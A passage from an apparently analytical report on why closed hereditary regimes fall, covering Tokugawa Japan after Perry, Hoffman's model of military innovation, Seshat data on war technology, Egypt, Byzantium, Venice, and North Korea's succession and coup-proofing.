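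Lords collected taxes in rice, which they had to sell for cash, mainly in Osaka, and they borrowed from merchants there between harvests. Trade boomed, and by the eighteenth century Edo had more than a million people, more than London had in 1801. But farmers were growing more rice, which lowered its price, so the lords' tax income lost value while the lords' expenses kept rising. The shogunate also relied on rice taxes and had the same problem.

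### Did Japan give up guns?

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use Japan as an example of how foreigners can destabilise a state. Citing Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), they write that Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, and that the American fleet's visit in 1853 made the government adopt them again. Most English-language versions of the story rely on *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English.

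*Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) summarises later findings by Japanese historians, which contradict Perrin. Peasants in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns rose to 586 by 1836. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and warriors had only 200. The shogunate also required lords to keep guns ready for war, and the small domain of Mibu had to store 80.

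Peasants used their guns mostly to hunt and to keep boar and deer off the crops. Shooting at people largely disappeared. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village that used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Enomoto describes an informal understanding that neither lords nor protesting peasants would shoot at each other. Protesters who brought guns fired them only as signals.

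Perrin was right that gun-making declined. Gunsmiths in Sakai, one of the main centres, made thousands of guns a year in the 1650s and far fewer by 1700, because there were no wars and the shogunate controlled sales. Designs changed little, so many Japanese soldiers in 1853 still carried matchlocks, as their ancestors had in the sixteenth century. These guns fire by touching a smouldering cord to the powder. Lecture slides from the University of Tokyo mention a reading of Perrin's thesis as the "abandonment or interruption of military revolution", and "interruption" is the more accurate word.

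Japan is therefore good evidence that an isolated state can stop improving a useful weapon, but not that it can give one up. The shogunate began to rearm before the Americans arrived. In 1841 it had a gunnery expert from Nagasaki demonstrate Western-style drill and artillery near Edo.

### The Opium War and Perry

News that Britain had defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42 reached Edo through Nagasaki. Since 1825 the shogunate had required coastal domains to fire on any Western ship that came near. In 1842 it told them instead to give such ships fuel and water and send them away. It also made the lords pay for coastal defences. Amyx describes how some raised taxes to do so, which provoked protests, and a lord who could not keep order risked losing his domain.

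According to the Association for Asian Studies, some officials wanted to give way until Japan was strong enough to resist, while others feared that this would show weakness and encourage the lords to rebel. In 1852 the Dutch warned that an American expedition was coming, but the shogunate made few preparations.

Commodore Matthew Perry sailed into the mouth of Edo Bay in July 1853 with four warships, two of them steamers. He delivered a letter from the American president asking for trade, supplies and good treatment for shipwrecked sailors, and said he would return for an answer with a larger force. The shogunate understood that refusal could mean bombardment. Edo's food also came largely by sea, so a few ships at the entrance to the bay could have starved the city.

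The shogunate's leading minister, Abe Masahiro, asked all the lords how to respond to Perry's demands, including the outer lords, whom the Tokugawa had kept out of national affairs for two and a half centuries. He probably hoped for a united front. Many of the lords opposed the demands, but few offered a realistic way to refuse them. Abe got no agreement, and he had set a precedent for consulting the lords.

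The treaty of 1854 opened two small ports, Shimoda and Hakodate, to American ships needing supplies, and allowed a consul. The treaty of 1858 opened more ports to trade in stages, fixed Japan's import duties, and let Americans accused of crimes in Japan be tried by their own consul instead of a Japanese court. Britain, France, Russia and the Netherlands soon obtained similar terms. The Japanese came to call these the unequal treaties, because Japan received no such rights in return.

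### Buying gold with silver

The 1858 treaty let foreigners exchange their coins for Japanese coins of the same metal, weight for weight, and take Japanese gold and silver out of the country. But the main silver coin, the *ichibu*, was worth much more than its metal because the shogunate had fixed its value at a quarter of a *koban*, the standard gold coin. As a result, a gram of gold cost about 5 grams of silver in Japan, compared with about 15 on the world market.

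When the ports opened in July 1859, a trader with four Mexican silver dollars, the usual trading coin in East Asia, could do the following:

| Step | Rate | What the trader holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bring silver to Yokohama | – | 4 dollars |
| Exchange it by weight | 3 ichibu per dollar | 12 ichibu |
| Buy gold coins at the official rate | 4 ichibu per koban | 3 koban |
| Sell the gold in Shanghai | About 4 dollars per koban | About 12 dollars |

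The trader had tripled his money in a few weeks, less the cost of shipping and exchange, and could start again with 12 dollars. But Japanese dealers soon raised the price of gold coins, and officials rationed the silver coins, so later traders made less. Estimates of how much gold left the country differ by a factor of ten or more.

In 1860 the shogunate ended the trade by issuing a new koban with less than a third as much gold. Anyone with old gold coins could now exchange them for about three times as many new ones, which suddenly put much more money in circulation and raised prices. Foreign demand for silk and tea also raised prices, as did the debased coins the shogunate minted to pay its bills. By 1866 rice in Osaka cost several times what it had in 1859. Samurai on fixed stipends suffered badly, and many blamed the foreigners and the government that had let them in.

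### The heir and the great elder

The shogun Iesada, who took office in 1853, was in poor health and had no children. One possible heir was Tokugawa Yoshinobu, a capable young man whose father headed Mito, a branch of the Tokugawa family. Reforming lords, including the lord of Satsuma, supported him and hoped to have a say in his government. The inner lords preferred Iesada's cousin Iemochi, a boy of twelve with a closer claim by blood.

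The choice of heir became part of the quarrel over the 1858 treaty. The shogunate had asked Emperor Kōmei in Kyoto to approve the treaty, expecting a formality, since emperors had reigned without power for centuries. He refused. In June 1858 Ii Naosuke, an inner lord, became great elder, a kind of emergency chief minister. Within weeks his government signed the treaty without the emperor's approval and named Iemochi heir. Ii then put Yoshinobu and several of his supporters under house arrest, punished about a hundred opponents and executed eight.

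On 24 March 1860, seventeen samurai from Mito and one from Satsuma killed Ii among his guards outside a gate of Edo castle during a snowstorm. Mito belonged to the shogun's relatives. The succession had gone through without fighting, but the losers in the dispute now had a cause they could respectably support in public, because they could say they were defending the emperor's wishes.

The shogunate tried to recover by strengthening its ties to the court. It arranged for Iemochi to marry the emperor's sister and promised in return to expel the foreigners within ten years, though it had no means of doing so.

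### The lords go home

In 1862 Shimazu Hisamitsu, the father of Satsuma's young lord, marched to Kyoto with about a thousand men and then escorted an imperial envoy to Edo to demand reforms. That autumn the shogunate reduced alternate attendance to about 100 days every three years and allowed the lords' families to leave. It said the domains needed the money for defence.

Many of the hostages left Edo almost at once, which suggests that fear had kept them there more than Amyx's account of shared interests allows. She is convincing on what followed. The lords began to gather in Kyoto, where they could deal with the court and one another without supervision. When the shogunate tried to restore the old rules in 1864, most lords ignored it.

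Meanwhile, the two strongest outer domains learned about modern war by fighting foreigners. On Hisamitsu's way home, his guards killed Charles Richardson, an English merchant who had ridden too close to the procession. Britain demanded compensation from both the shogunate and Satsuma. The shogunate paid £100,000, but Satsuma refused, and in August 1863 British warships bombarded its capital, Kagoshima. Satsuma then paid its £25,000 with a loan from the shogunate that it never repaid.

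Chōshū began firing on Western ships in the straits beside its territory in June 1863, on the date the court had set for expelling foreigners. In September 1864 a British, French, Dutch and American fleet destroyed its guns. The shogunate had to promise three million dollars in compensation for Chōshū's attacks, even though Chōshū was its enemy.

Leaders in both domains concluded that they could not expel the foreigners and needed their weapons. In 1865 Chōshū bought about 7,300 rifles through Thomas Glover, a Scottish merchant in Nagasaki. The Western powers had agreed not to sell arms to Chōshū, so Satsuma placed the order in its own name. The edicts of the 1630s had been meant to prevent such purchases, and the shogunate had enforced them most closely in Nagasaki.

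### The war against Chōshū and the end of the shogunate

In 1864 Chōshū troops attacked the imperial palace in Kyoto, trying to regain influence over the emperor. The shogunate sent an army, and Chōshū submitted without a battle. But within months radicals took over the domain in a short civil war. Their new rifle units included peasants and townsmen as well as samurai. In March 1866 Chōshū and Satsuma, until then bitter rivals, made a secret alliance.

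The shogunate attacked again that summer. It called up more than 100,000 men against several thousand, but Satsuma refused to take part, and many lords who did send troops saw no reason to fight hard. As Amyx explains, a lord who joined the campaign had to raise taxes or borrow, and risked unrest at home. People rioted over the price of rice in Edo, Osaka and the countryside. Chōshū's smaller army was better armed and won on nearly every front. In August Iemochi died in Osaka, aged twenty, and the shogunate used his death as a reason to stop.

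Yoshinobu, who had been passed over for shogun in 1858, took the office in January 1867. He was an energetic reformer and brought in French officers to train a modern army. But on 9 November 1867, with Satsuma and Chōshū preparing for war, he offered to return his powers to the emperor. Another outer domain, Tosa, had proposed the idea. Yoshinobu probably expected to lead a new council of lords, since he would still hold far more land than anyone else.

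Satsuma did not let him. On 3 January 1868 its troops and their allies seized the palace gates in Kyoto, abolished the shogunate in the name of the fifteen-year-old Emperor Meiji, and then demanded that Yoshinobu give up his lands. He sent about 15,000 men towards the city. On 27 January around 5,000 troops, mostly from Satsuma and Chōshū, met them at Toba and Fushimi. The smaller force won within four days, partly because it displayed an imperial banner that marked its opponents as rebels, and some of the shogun's allies changed sides. Yoshinobu fled by sea to Edo, and his officials surrendered the castle there that spring without a fight. His supporters in the north held out until June 1869. The war killed about 8,000 people in all.

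The Tokugawa regime fell rather than broke down, because nobody restored its rules. The victors said they were restoring the emperor, but they soon dismantled the whole order of hereditary lords, including their own lords. They abolished the domains in 1871, and by 1876 they had ended the samurai's stipends and their right to wear swords in public. The Satsuma samurai who rebelled in 1877 did not try to bring back a shogun.

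### Foreign pressure or decay at home

Many historians, especially Marxists in Japan, have thought that the regime was failing long before Perry. The evidence starts in the 1830s, when crops failed for several years. In 1837 a former police official led a rising in Osaka that burned much of the city. The shogunate also struggled to control its own allies. In 1843 it ordered lords with land around Edo and Osaka to exchange it for land elsewhere, but they objected so strongly that it withdrew the order and dismissed the minister responsible. By 1850 Satsuma, one of the shogunate's oldest enemies, had repaired its finances by telling its creditors that it would repay about five million gold coins over 250 years without interest, and by making large profits from sugar.

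In Amyx's version of this argument, the system's own success weakened it. Peace left the samurai poor and out of practice, commerce shifted wealth from lords to merchants, and alternate attendance kept the lords away from castles that guarded the coast. But in her account, too, the balance collapsed only when foreign powers arrived.

The domestic explanation doesn't easily account for when the shogunate fell. It had been short of money since about 1700, and Satsuma and Chōshū had resented it since 1600, but no lord had gone to war with it in more than two centuries. The regime fell fifteen years after Perry's arrival in 1853, and nearly every step in its fall followed from the foreigners' demands. The shogunate consulted the lords about Perry's letter, asked the emperor to approve the treaty, and let the hostages go because of the cost of coastal defence.

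Foreign pressure alone does not bring down every regime. China's Qing dynasty lost the Opium War and in 1860 lost its capital to a British and French army, yet it ruled until 1912. Siam, now Thailand, signed an unequal treaty with Britain in 1855 and kept its monarchy. Japan differed in having some 260 lords with their own armies and treasuries. They had stayed quiet partly because they could not get foreign weapons or meet freely to plan a revolt. Holding off outside powers was therefore the first requirement the shogunate failed to meet, and faction followed once the lords could do both. No Western government tried to overthrow the shogunate, and France was helping it to rearm.

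Poor finances probably affected who won more than whether there was a fight. The shogunate had warships, French instructors and customs revenue from the new ports, and a few more years might have made it too strong to attack. Satsuma and Chōshū feared this, which is one reason they did not wait to see what Yoshinobu's council of lords would do.

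## Did military advances abroad bring these regimes down?

Several of these regimes may have fallen because they stopped improving their weapons while their rivals kept improving theirs, until a rival arrived with a force they could not match. The Ottoman bombards of 1453, Napoleon's army in 1797 and the American steamships of 1853 seem to fit this explanation.

In this section, a "military advance" is a weapon, or a way of raising and organising troops, that outsiders had developed and the regime had not. An attacker who had the same weapons and simply brought more men doesn't count.

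### Why rivals at war improve their weapons

The economic historian Philip Hoffman worked out the mechanism to explain why Europeans led the world in gunpowder weapons by the eighteenth century, although the technology came from China and armies in Asia and the Middle East had used it expertly. Competition among European states, the usual explanation, is not enough, because war was common among premodern societies everywhere, as Scheidel (2017) points out in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, an essay on Hoffman's book of that name. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, Hoffman argues that western Europe's wars took a peculiar form, a winner-take-all tournament.

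In his model two rulers decide whether to fight over a prize, such as a province or a trade route. Each ruler's chance of winning is his share of all the military resources that the two put in. Both choose to fight only if

P/b ≥ (1 + c₂/c₁)²

- P is the value of the prize.
- b is the fixed cost of having an army or navy at all.
- c₁ is what a unit of military resources costs the ruler who can raise them more cheaply.
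- c₂ is what the same unit costs his rival. Both costs include political ones, such as elite resistance to taxes.

If the two rulers have equal costs, they will fight only if the prize is worth at least four times the fixed cost. If one ruler's costs are three times the other's, he has a one-in-four chance of winning, and after paying for his troops he can expect to gain a sixteenth of the prize. He will fight only if the prize is worth at least 16 times the fixed cost. Otherwise he stays out, and the stronger ruler takes the prize without a war.

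Weapons improve through use in this model. Each unit of resources that a ruler spends on war is another chance to hit on a better gun, ship or drill, and the loser copies the winner before the next war. Rapid improvement therefore depends on four conditions:

- Wars are frequent, which requires valuable prizes and rivals of similar strength.
- Rulers can raise large sums for war without losing the support of their elites.
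- They fight mainly with gunpowder weapons, which had more room for improvement than older ones.
- They can easily copy what their enemies do.

Western Europe met these conditions for centuries. *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence* (Hoffman, 2011) used prices from England, France and Germany to show that the military sector became steadily more productive well before the industrial revolution. China did not meet the conditions. According to a review on the economic history site EH.Net, also titled *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, Hoffman shows that China collected little tax, defended against nomads with money that might have gone to a navy, and invested in gunpowder weapons only intermittently. The reviewer found his account of China's stagnation convincing.

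Japan came close to a tournament before 1600, when warring lords copied Portuguese guns and made them in large numbers. After the Tokugawa victory, no lord was strong enough to make a war worth starting, so nobody had much reason to pay for better guns.

The shogunate also deliberately restricted large warships. In 1635 it forbade lords to build ships that could carry more than 500 koku, or about 75 tonnes of rice. It soon exempted merchant ships, but the ban on large warships lasted until a few months after Perry's first visit in 1853. The rule protected the shogunate from its own lords but left Japan without a navy.

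The model fits Venice differently. After 1718 the republic behaved like the model's high-cost ruler, who does best by staying out of wars, so it learned nothing from the wars its neighbours fought.

Byzantium doesn't fit this explanation. It was at war with neighbours for most of its history, so it had a strong incentive to improve its weapons, but it still fell.

### How a small gap grows

If outsiders' military capacity grew 1% a year faster than the regime's, their strength relative to the regime would grow by a factor of e^(0.01 × 214), or about 8.5, over 214 years. That is the time between the expulsion of the Portuguese from Japan in 1639 and Perry's arrival in 1853. The result depends heavily on the growth rate, and 1% is only illustrative because nobody has a reliable measure of either side's military capacity.

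| Yearly gap in growth | Change in relative strength over 79 years (Venice's neutrality, 1718–1797) | Change in relative strength over 214 years (Japan, 1639–1853) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 1.5 times | 2.9 times |
| 1% | 2.2 times | 8.5 times |
| 2% | 4.9 times | 72 times |

A regime can fall behind for a long time without any visible harm. In the 1630s the shogunate could field 120,000 men near Nagasaki, while a European state would have had to ship its soldiers halfway round the world. If the shogunate began with ten times the strength of any force that could land in Japan, and foreign strength grew 1% a year faster than its own, the advantage would have lasted 230 years. For most of that time officials would have had little evidence that the policy was failing.

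In 1808 the British frigate *Phaeton* entered Nagasaki harbour under a Dutch flag, seized two Dutchmen and demanded supplies. The garrison was far below its proper strength, and the magistrate gave in and then killed himself. The *Phaeton* was an ordinary sailing warship, so the military gap between Japan and Britain was already serious before steam. Steam and explosive shells then widened the gap within a few decades, and a constant growth rate cannot represent that faster change.

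### What the Seshat data show

Hoffman's theory concerns gunpowder. For earlier periods, the best evidence comes from the Seshat databank. In *Rise of the war machines* (2021), Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues checked 373 societies in 35 regions for 46 military technologies, including metals, bows, armour, horses and fortifications. They added these up to give each region a score for each century, then tested which conditions in one century predicted the score in the next.

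A region's own earlier score was by far the best predictor. The next best was the spread of iron and cavalry, followed by world population, cultural similarity to well-armed societies and closeness to the Silk Routes, the trade routes across Eurasia. Farm productivity had a weaker and less reliable effect. A state's own population, territory and quality of government had no detectable effect.

A large and well-run state therefore had no special advantage in weapons, and its level depended mostly on what was in use around it and how well connected it was. This matters for closed regimes because it suggests a second way to fall behind, besides having no rivals. Turchin and colleagues drew on an older equation for the growth of technology:

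dT/dt = kNT

T is the level of technology, N is the number of people who might invent something, and k is a constant. Technology grows faster when there are more potential inventors and more existing inventions to build on. For the world as a whole, N is everyone, but a country that cut itself off completely would have only its own people. Japan had about 3% of the world's population in 1800, so under this equation complete isolation would have slowed its technological growth to about 3% of the world's rate. Japan's position was never that bad, because the Dutch kept bringing books and instruments to Nagasaki.

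The data do not test closure directly, because no variable records whether a state restricted foreign contact. They miss gradual improvement because they record each technology only as present or absent. A Japanese matchlock, for example, would count the same in 1850 as in 1650. Turchin and colleagues also combined invention with adoption, and they describe their causal conclusions as provisional.

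A second study, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, asked what made states larger and more complex. It tested 17 possible causes, including trade, irrigation, class conflict and religion, in more than 100,000 combinations. Only farming and warfare had a consistent effect, and the spread of iron and cavalry had the strongest. The largest states grew in steps after new weapons spread:

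| New technology | What followed |
| --- | --- |
| Bronze weapons, from about 3000 BC | The first states of more than 100,000 square kilometres, including Old Kingdom Egypt |
| Chariots and composite bows | States about ten times as large, including New Kingdom Egypt at over 1 million |
| Iron and cavalry, from about 1000 BC | Empires of more than 3 million, three or four centuries after cavalry arrived |
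| Gunpowder weapons | European colonial empires, after 300 to 400 years |

Four steps is a small sample for inferring a rule, and a lag of three or four centuries leaves room for many other causes. But if the link is real, a new weapon can endanger a regime that has already adopted it, because it also helps neighbouring states grow. The regime can copy its neighbours' cavalry much more easily than their size.

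### Egypt and the chariot

The chariot that reached Egypt was light, had two wheels and carried a driver and an archer. The archer used a composite bow, made of wood, horn and sinew glued together. It was short enough to use from a moving chariot and more powerful than a plain wooden bow of the same length.

It now looks doubtful that the Hyksos used chariots to conquer northern Egypt, as older accounts claimed, because burials at Avaris suggest a takeover from within. Historians usually credit the Hyksos with bringing chariots to Egypt, but the earliest Egyptian texts to mention chariots come from the war to drive the Hyksos out, about a century after they took power. Chariots may have arrived while the Hyksos were ruling, too late to have helped them take power.

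The Theban kings adopted the chariot in time. Egyptian craftsmen made a lighter version, and World History Encyclopedia's *Egyptian Empire* describes chariots manned by archers as one of Egypt's most significant military assets. The new army also had bronze battle axes and the khopesh, a curved bronze sword. After Ahmose took Avaris, he besieged Sharuhen for three years. This town, in or near the Negev, was probably under Hyksos control. His successors made it policy to attack possible enemies abroad before they could reach Egypt. Within about a century, Thutmose III's scribes recorded 924 chariots captured at Megiddo, in what is now Israel.

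A foreign advance thus helped restore the pharaohs' rule and made it stronger than before. New Kingdom Egypt was the first state to cover more than a million square kilometres, according to the 2022 study by Turchin and colleagues.

Egypt's later conquerors had no important weapon that Egypt lacked. When Persia invaded in 343 BC, both sides had thousands of Greek mercenaries. At Actium in 31 BC, Cleopatra's ally Antony commanded Roman legions against Octavian's Roman legions. The conquerors' advantage was their size. In an article on the 2021 study, Turchin and Hoyer list Persia, Rome and Han China as the few states that survived the wave of ancient military innovation and grew into megaempires. Persia and Rome both conquered Egypt. If new weapons contributed to Egypt's fall, they did so by making large empires possible.

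### Causing a fall or finishing a weak regime

We can judge how much an advance mattered by asking whether the regime would probably have survived several more decades without it, with everything else the same. The simulation in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* gives a rough comparison of advances and internal trouble. In that model, a state can seize a region if it sends 20% more warriors there than the defender does, and a civil war roughly halves the defender's strength. A neighbour that was evenly matched before the civil war is then about twice as strong as either faction, without any new weapon. If the neighbour instead grew 1% a year faster than the defender, it would take 69 years to become twice as strong.

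Small advances can also matter between equals. In the simulation, an evenly matched neighbour would reach the 20% threshold in only 18 years at the same gap. The threshold and the 1% are assumptions, and a faction fighting closer to its own supplies recovers some of the lost strength. Even so, a civil war could plausibly do as much damage as neglecting technology for a lifetime.

| Event | Outsiders' military advance | State of the regime | Part the advance played |
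| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egypt loses the north, about 1650 BC | Possibly chariots and composite bows | Kings were changing quickly | Probably small |
| Egypt's conquests of 525, 343 and 30 BC | None that mattered | Fairly stable in 525 and 343, weak in 30 | None directly |
| Constantinople, 1204 | None | A disputed throne and lost provinces | None |
| Constantinople, 1453 | Large bombards | Reduced to a city and a few territories | Finished a weak regime |
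| Venice, 1797 | Mass armies and new organisation | United, but small and without allies | A main cause |
| Japan, 1853–1868 | Steam warships and shell guns | At peace, but short of money | Started the fall |

The conquest of Constantinople in 1204 is the clearest counterexample. The crusaders got over the walls from ships' masts and ladders, using weapons that the Byzantines also had. The empire knew how to build a navy but had neglected its fleet, which might otherwise have stopped them at sea. According to Niketas Choniates, the fleet's commander had sold off the anchors, sails and other gear.

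Guns probably determined when Constantinople fell in 1453 but had much less to do with why the Byzantine Empire fell. The Ottomans took most of Byzantium's European land in the fourteenth century, before they had guns that could break a strong wall. Without the bombards, the city might have survived that siege and perhaps another, but it would still have been a single city surrounded by the much larger Ottoman state.

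Venice in 1797 is harder to classify, because French military advances were not mainly in equipment. Austrian muskets and cannon were about as good as French ones. In August 1793 the revolutionary government declared that every French citizen was at the service of the army, and by the following year it had about 750,000 men under arms. *Model Selection in Historical Research Using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, a statistical study of battles, notes that citizen armies let states expand their forces to the limits of pre-industrial supply. Eloranta and Hoffman, in *Cliometric Approaches to War*, also see the wars of this period as having changed the nature of warfare. French generals divided these large armies into units that marched separately, lived off the land and came together to fight.

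Venice was too small to have beaten even an old-fashioned army from a great power. It had survived because its neighbours kept one another in check, and the new French army upset that balance by defeating Austria. The advance in warfare affected Venice mostly through its neighbours, but it still passes the test as a cause, because without it the republic would quite possibly have continued into the nineteenth century.

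Japan is the best example of the claimed pattern. Foreign steamships could enter Edo Bay against wind and tide, and their guns fired shells that exploded inside wooden buildings and hulls. Japan had been at peace for over two centuries, and its rulers had discouraged the kind of competition that produces new weapons. The government fell within fifteen years of the steamships' arrival. Even in this case, the foreign ships only forced the regime into concessions, and its own lords then bought the new weapons and used them against it.

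Military advances abroad therefore explain one of the four falls and, with qualifications, a second. The other two regimes lost to larger powers, in Byzantium's case after its own rulers had done much of the damage.

### Why some regimes adopted new weapons in time

Time was part of the reason. The Theban kings had about a century, and the Hyksos did not occupy their home territory, so they could learn from the enemy while staying independent. Russia had less time, but enough. At Narva in 1700, a Swedish army of about 10,000 destroyed a Russian army more than three times as large. The Swedish king then went to fight in Poland, which gave Tsar Peter I time to recruit a new army, hire foreign officers and replace his lost cannon, partly by melting down church bells. He beat the Swedes at Poltava in 1709, and the tsars ruled for another two centuries. The Venetians had about two months between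 the revolt of Bergamo and the vote to dissolve the republic, though they had wasted several years before that.

Money and access to a seller mattered too. The last Byzantine emperor could not afford the gun-founder who later worked for the sultan. Ethiopia's emperor Menelik II could buy arms from several European states that wanted influence in the region. One of them, Italy, then tried to make Ethiopia a protectorate. At Adwa in 1896, about 100,000 Ethiopians, most with firearms, defeated fewer than 20,000 Italian and colonial troops. The monarchy lasted until 1974, apart from five years of Italian occupation.

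Some advances also threaten the political order that adopts them. An Egyptian king could add a chariot corps without changing who ruled. A citizen army is much riskier for a closed regime, because it arms people who have no share in power. Prussia managed this after Napoleon defeated it in 1806. The government freed the serfs, let commoners become officers and introduced universal conscription in 1814. Its kings kept their throne until 1918. Venice would have had to arm the people of its mainland, who had no vote, and some of the nobles there were ready to revolt.

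The shogunate adopted foreign weapons quickly once it tried. It opened a naval school with Dutch instructors in 1855, and in 1860 one of its steamships crossed the Pacific to San Francisco. By 1868 it had the strongest fleet in Japan. But rifles were cheap enough for a single domain to buy thousands, so the shogunate's enemies rearmed too. Like the lords of Satsuma and Chōshū, Menelik built up his arsenal as a provincial ruler, before he became emperor in 1889. But he wanted the throne and kept it much as it was, whereas the lords who defeated the shogun did not want his office.

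## North Korea: a closed hereditary regime that has survived

Tokugawa Japan controlled foreign contact for two centuries and then could not resist a foreign fleet. Bryan Caplan thought that totalitarian states, which try to control almost every part of life, face a similar danger if they isolate themselves, but are also in danger if they open up. If officials can see that people in freer countries are richer and happier, they lose faith in their own system, and sooner or later one of these doubters becomes leader. If the state cuts off contact, it cannot borrow ideas and falls behind, until foreign countries can remove its rulers at little risk. Caplan expected a "hermit kingdom" to gain a few generations through isolation and then lose to its neighbours.

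North Korea is the closest thing to a test of this prediction. Kim Il Sung founded it in 1948 with help from the Soviet Union, which had occupied the northern half of Korea, and his grandson Kim Jong Un rules it now.

### Caplan on the Soviet Union and China

Caplan based his argument on what happened after Stalin and Mao died. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed Stalin, kept the one-party state but killed far fewer people, freed most of the slave labourers and let some of Stalin's critics publish. Party members learned from their own leaders that Stalin had been a tyrant, and many lost heart. The colleagues who removed Khrushchev in 1964 stopped the public criticism, but they grew old in office, and by 1985 it was hard to find a reliable veteran of Stalin's time to take over. The Politburo chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. In China, Deng Xiaoping won power soon after Mao's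 death in 1976, in effect returned farming to private households, and moved towards a market economy.

Caplan thinks both countries changed because their new leaders were not ruthless enough. In a blog post, Caplan (2010) wrote that if Stalin had been in Gorbachev's place, he would have murdered a few million people and, like Kim Jong Il, "would still be in power today". Kim Jong Il, the second of North Korea's three rulers, kept power until he died in 2011.

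The Chinese case supports Caplan less well than the Soviet one, because the Communist Party still rules China. He replies that China stopped being totalitarian and became merely authoritarian, and that authoritarian regimes can safely allow more contact with freer countries because their subjects live reasonably well. So by this report's definition of a fall, such contact ended Mao's policies but not his regime.

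East Asia Forum's *North Korea is not Burma* (2012) argues that North Korea cannot open up as China did, because its propaganda has always claimed that life is better in the North than in the South. Burma's generals could weigh the risks and benefits of opening up, but North Koreans who learned the truth would have a richer, freer Korean state to join. East Germany, the nearest parallel, joined West Germany less than a year after the Berlin Wall opened in 1989. One parallel doesn't make the same outcome certain in Korea, but it gives the Kims good reason to fear opening up.

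North and South Korea had roughly equal incomes per head in the early 1970s, and South Korea's central bank now estimates the North's at about a thirtieth of the South's. If that is right, income per head grew nearly 7% a year faster in the South for fifty years. According to The Independent, life expectancy in 2018 was 12 years lower in the North. Caplan was therefore right that an isolated state would fall behind.

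### Two successions and a possible third

Kim Il Sung presented his son Kim Jong Il as heir at a party congress in 1980, so the elite had 14 years to get used to the idea before Kim Il Sung died in 1994. Kim Jong Un had much less time as heir. His father had a stroke in 2008, made him a general in 2010 and died in December 2011, when Kim Jong Un was about 27. Neither transfer met any known public resistance, according to The New Indian Express' *North Korean defectors view Kim Jong Un's daughter as his possible successor* (2026).

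The political scientist Jason Brownlee studied 258 autocrats since the Second World War who were not monarchs, to find out when elites accept a ruler's son as successor. He found that elites tend to accept the son if the ruler held power before the ruling party did, because such a party has no experience of choosing a leader. The son is then the obvious candidate, and choosing him avoids a fight, which is the reason Gordon Tullock gave for primogeniture. Kim Il Sung built his party around himself. In China, by contrast, Mao's colleagues arrested his politically ambitious widow within a month of his death.

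Kim Jong Un's childhood fits poorly with Caplan's theory, which implies that heirs who see the outside world make bad dictators. *The Great Successor*, Caplan's review on Bet On It of a biography by the journalist Anna Fifield, mentions that Kim attended a German-language state school in Switzerland. He came home and kept the system as it was. A ruler's son probably has less reason than an ordinary official to prefer the foreign system, since he would have no special status under it.

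The Kims do not automatically pass power to the eldest son. Kim Jong Un was not the eldest, as the South Korean professor Lim Eul-chul points out in RMF24's *Tajemnice dynastii Kimów*. A ruler who chooses among his children can pick the most suitable one, but the others remain possible rivals. Kim Jong Un's elder half-brother, Kim Jong Nam, lived abroad until 2017, when he died after two women smeared a nerve agent on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport. The United States and South Korea blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility.

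The next heir seems to be Kim Jong Un's daughter, Kim Ju Ae, who is about 13 and first appeared in public at a missile launch in November 2022. International Business Times' *Kim Jong Un's Daughter Ju Ae Emerges as North Korea's Likely Heir* reports that South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) said in 2024 that she was training to succeed her father, and by September 2026 that he had effectively designated her. The agency also believes that state media increasingly present her as a future military leader, according to Jung (2026), *N. Korea builds ‘military leader' narrative around Kim Ju-ae*. UA.News' *South Korean intelligence sees Kim Ju Ae as likely successor* reports that about 60% of her appearances have had a military theme.

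Other observers are less sure. Outlook India's *Kim Ju Ae* notes that she holds no formal post. In ABC News' *S. Korea trying to learn if Kim Jong Un has a son* (2026), experts doubt that elderly male officials would obey a woman, and point out that power could leave the Kim family if she married and passed it to her child. The NIS's knowledge of the family is incomplete. It reportedly told lawmakers in 2023 that she had an elder brother, and in December 2026 it was still checking whether he existed, according to The Korea Herald's *N. Korean leader believed to have child younger than his known daughter* (2026).

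Some experts also think that Kim, at 42, is too young to name an heir without weakening his own position, the crown-prince problem that troubled Byzantine emperors. But by Kokkonen and Sundell's reasoning, a young child is the safest kind of heir for a ruler. Kim's daughter would be in danger if he died soon, because someone would have to govern for her, and Byzantine regents often kept the throne for themselves.

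### Rewards, rival services and the execution of Jang Song Thaek

Dictators can lose power to a popular revolt or to a coup. Byman and Lind (2010), in *Pyongyang’s Survival Strategy*, identify six tools that the Kims have used against these threats: restrictive social policies, control of ideas and information, force, rewards for the elite, manipulation of foreign governments, and institutions designed to prevent coups. Dictators elsewhere have used all six, so Byman and Lind see nothing irrational or unique in how the Kims rule.

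The regime rewards a small group. Kim Il Sung formed a new ruling class from men who had fought the Japanese with him in Manchuria, and their descendants still hold many senior posts. Members of the elite get apartments in Pyongyang, imported goods and the right to run profitable trading companies, but they can lose all of these privileges at once.

Several North Korean security services watch the elite and each other. The secret police, the ordinary police and a separate military security command report upwards by different routes, while another force guards the leader. A general who wanted to seize power would have to win over people in several of these services, each of which could gain by exposing him. Venice's nobles created the Council of Ten for a similar purpose, but it protected them as a group against any one man, including the doge.

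The last open challenge from inside the party came in August 1956, when several senior officials criticised Kim Il Sung at a Central Committee meeting. He expelled them. The Soviet Union and China sent delegates who made him readmit them, but he purged the officials permanently after the delegates left and the pressure eased.

Jang Song Thaek, the husband of Kim Jong Il's sister, came closer to real power than anyone else outside the bloodline. He helped Kim Jong Un through his first two years in office and controlled much of the trade with China. In December 2013 guards led him out of a party meeting, and state television broadcast pictures of his arrest. Four days later a military court convicted him of plotting a coup, and the state executed him immediately. The evidence for the plot comes only from the regime that killed him, but he had his own money, followers and foreign contacts. Romanos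 Lekapenos had similar advantages when he took power from the boy emperor Constantine VII. Kim, however, was an adult whose security services obeyed him, and he removed Jang before Jang could challenge him.

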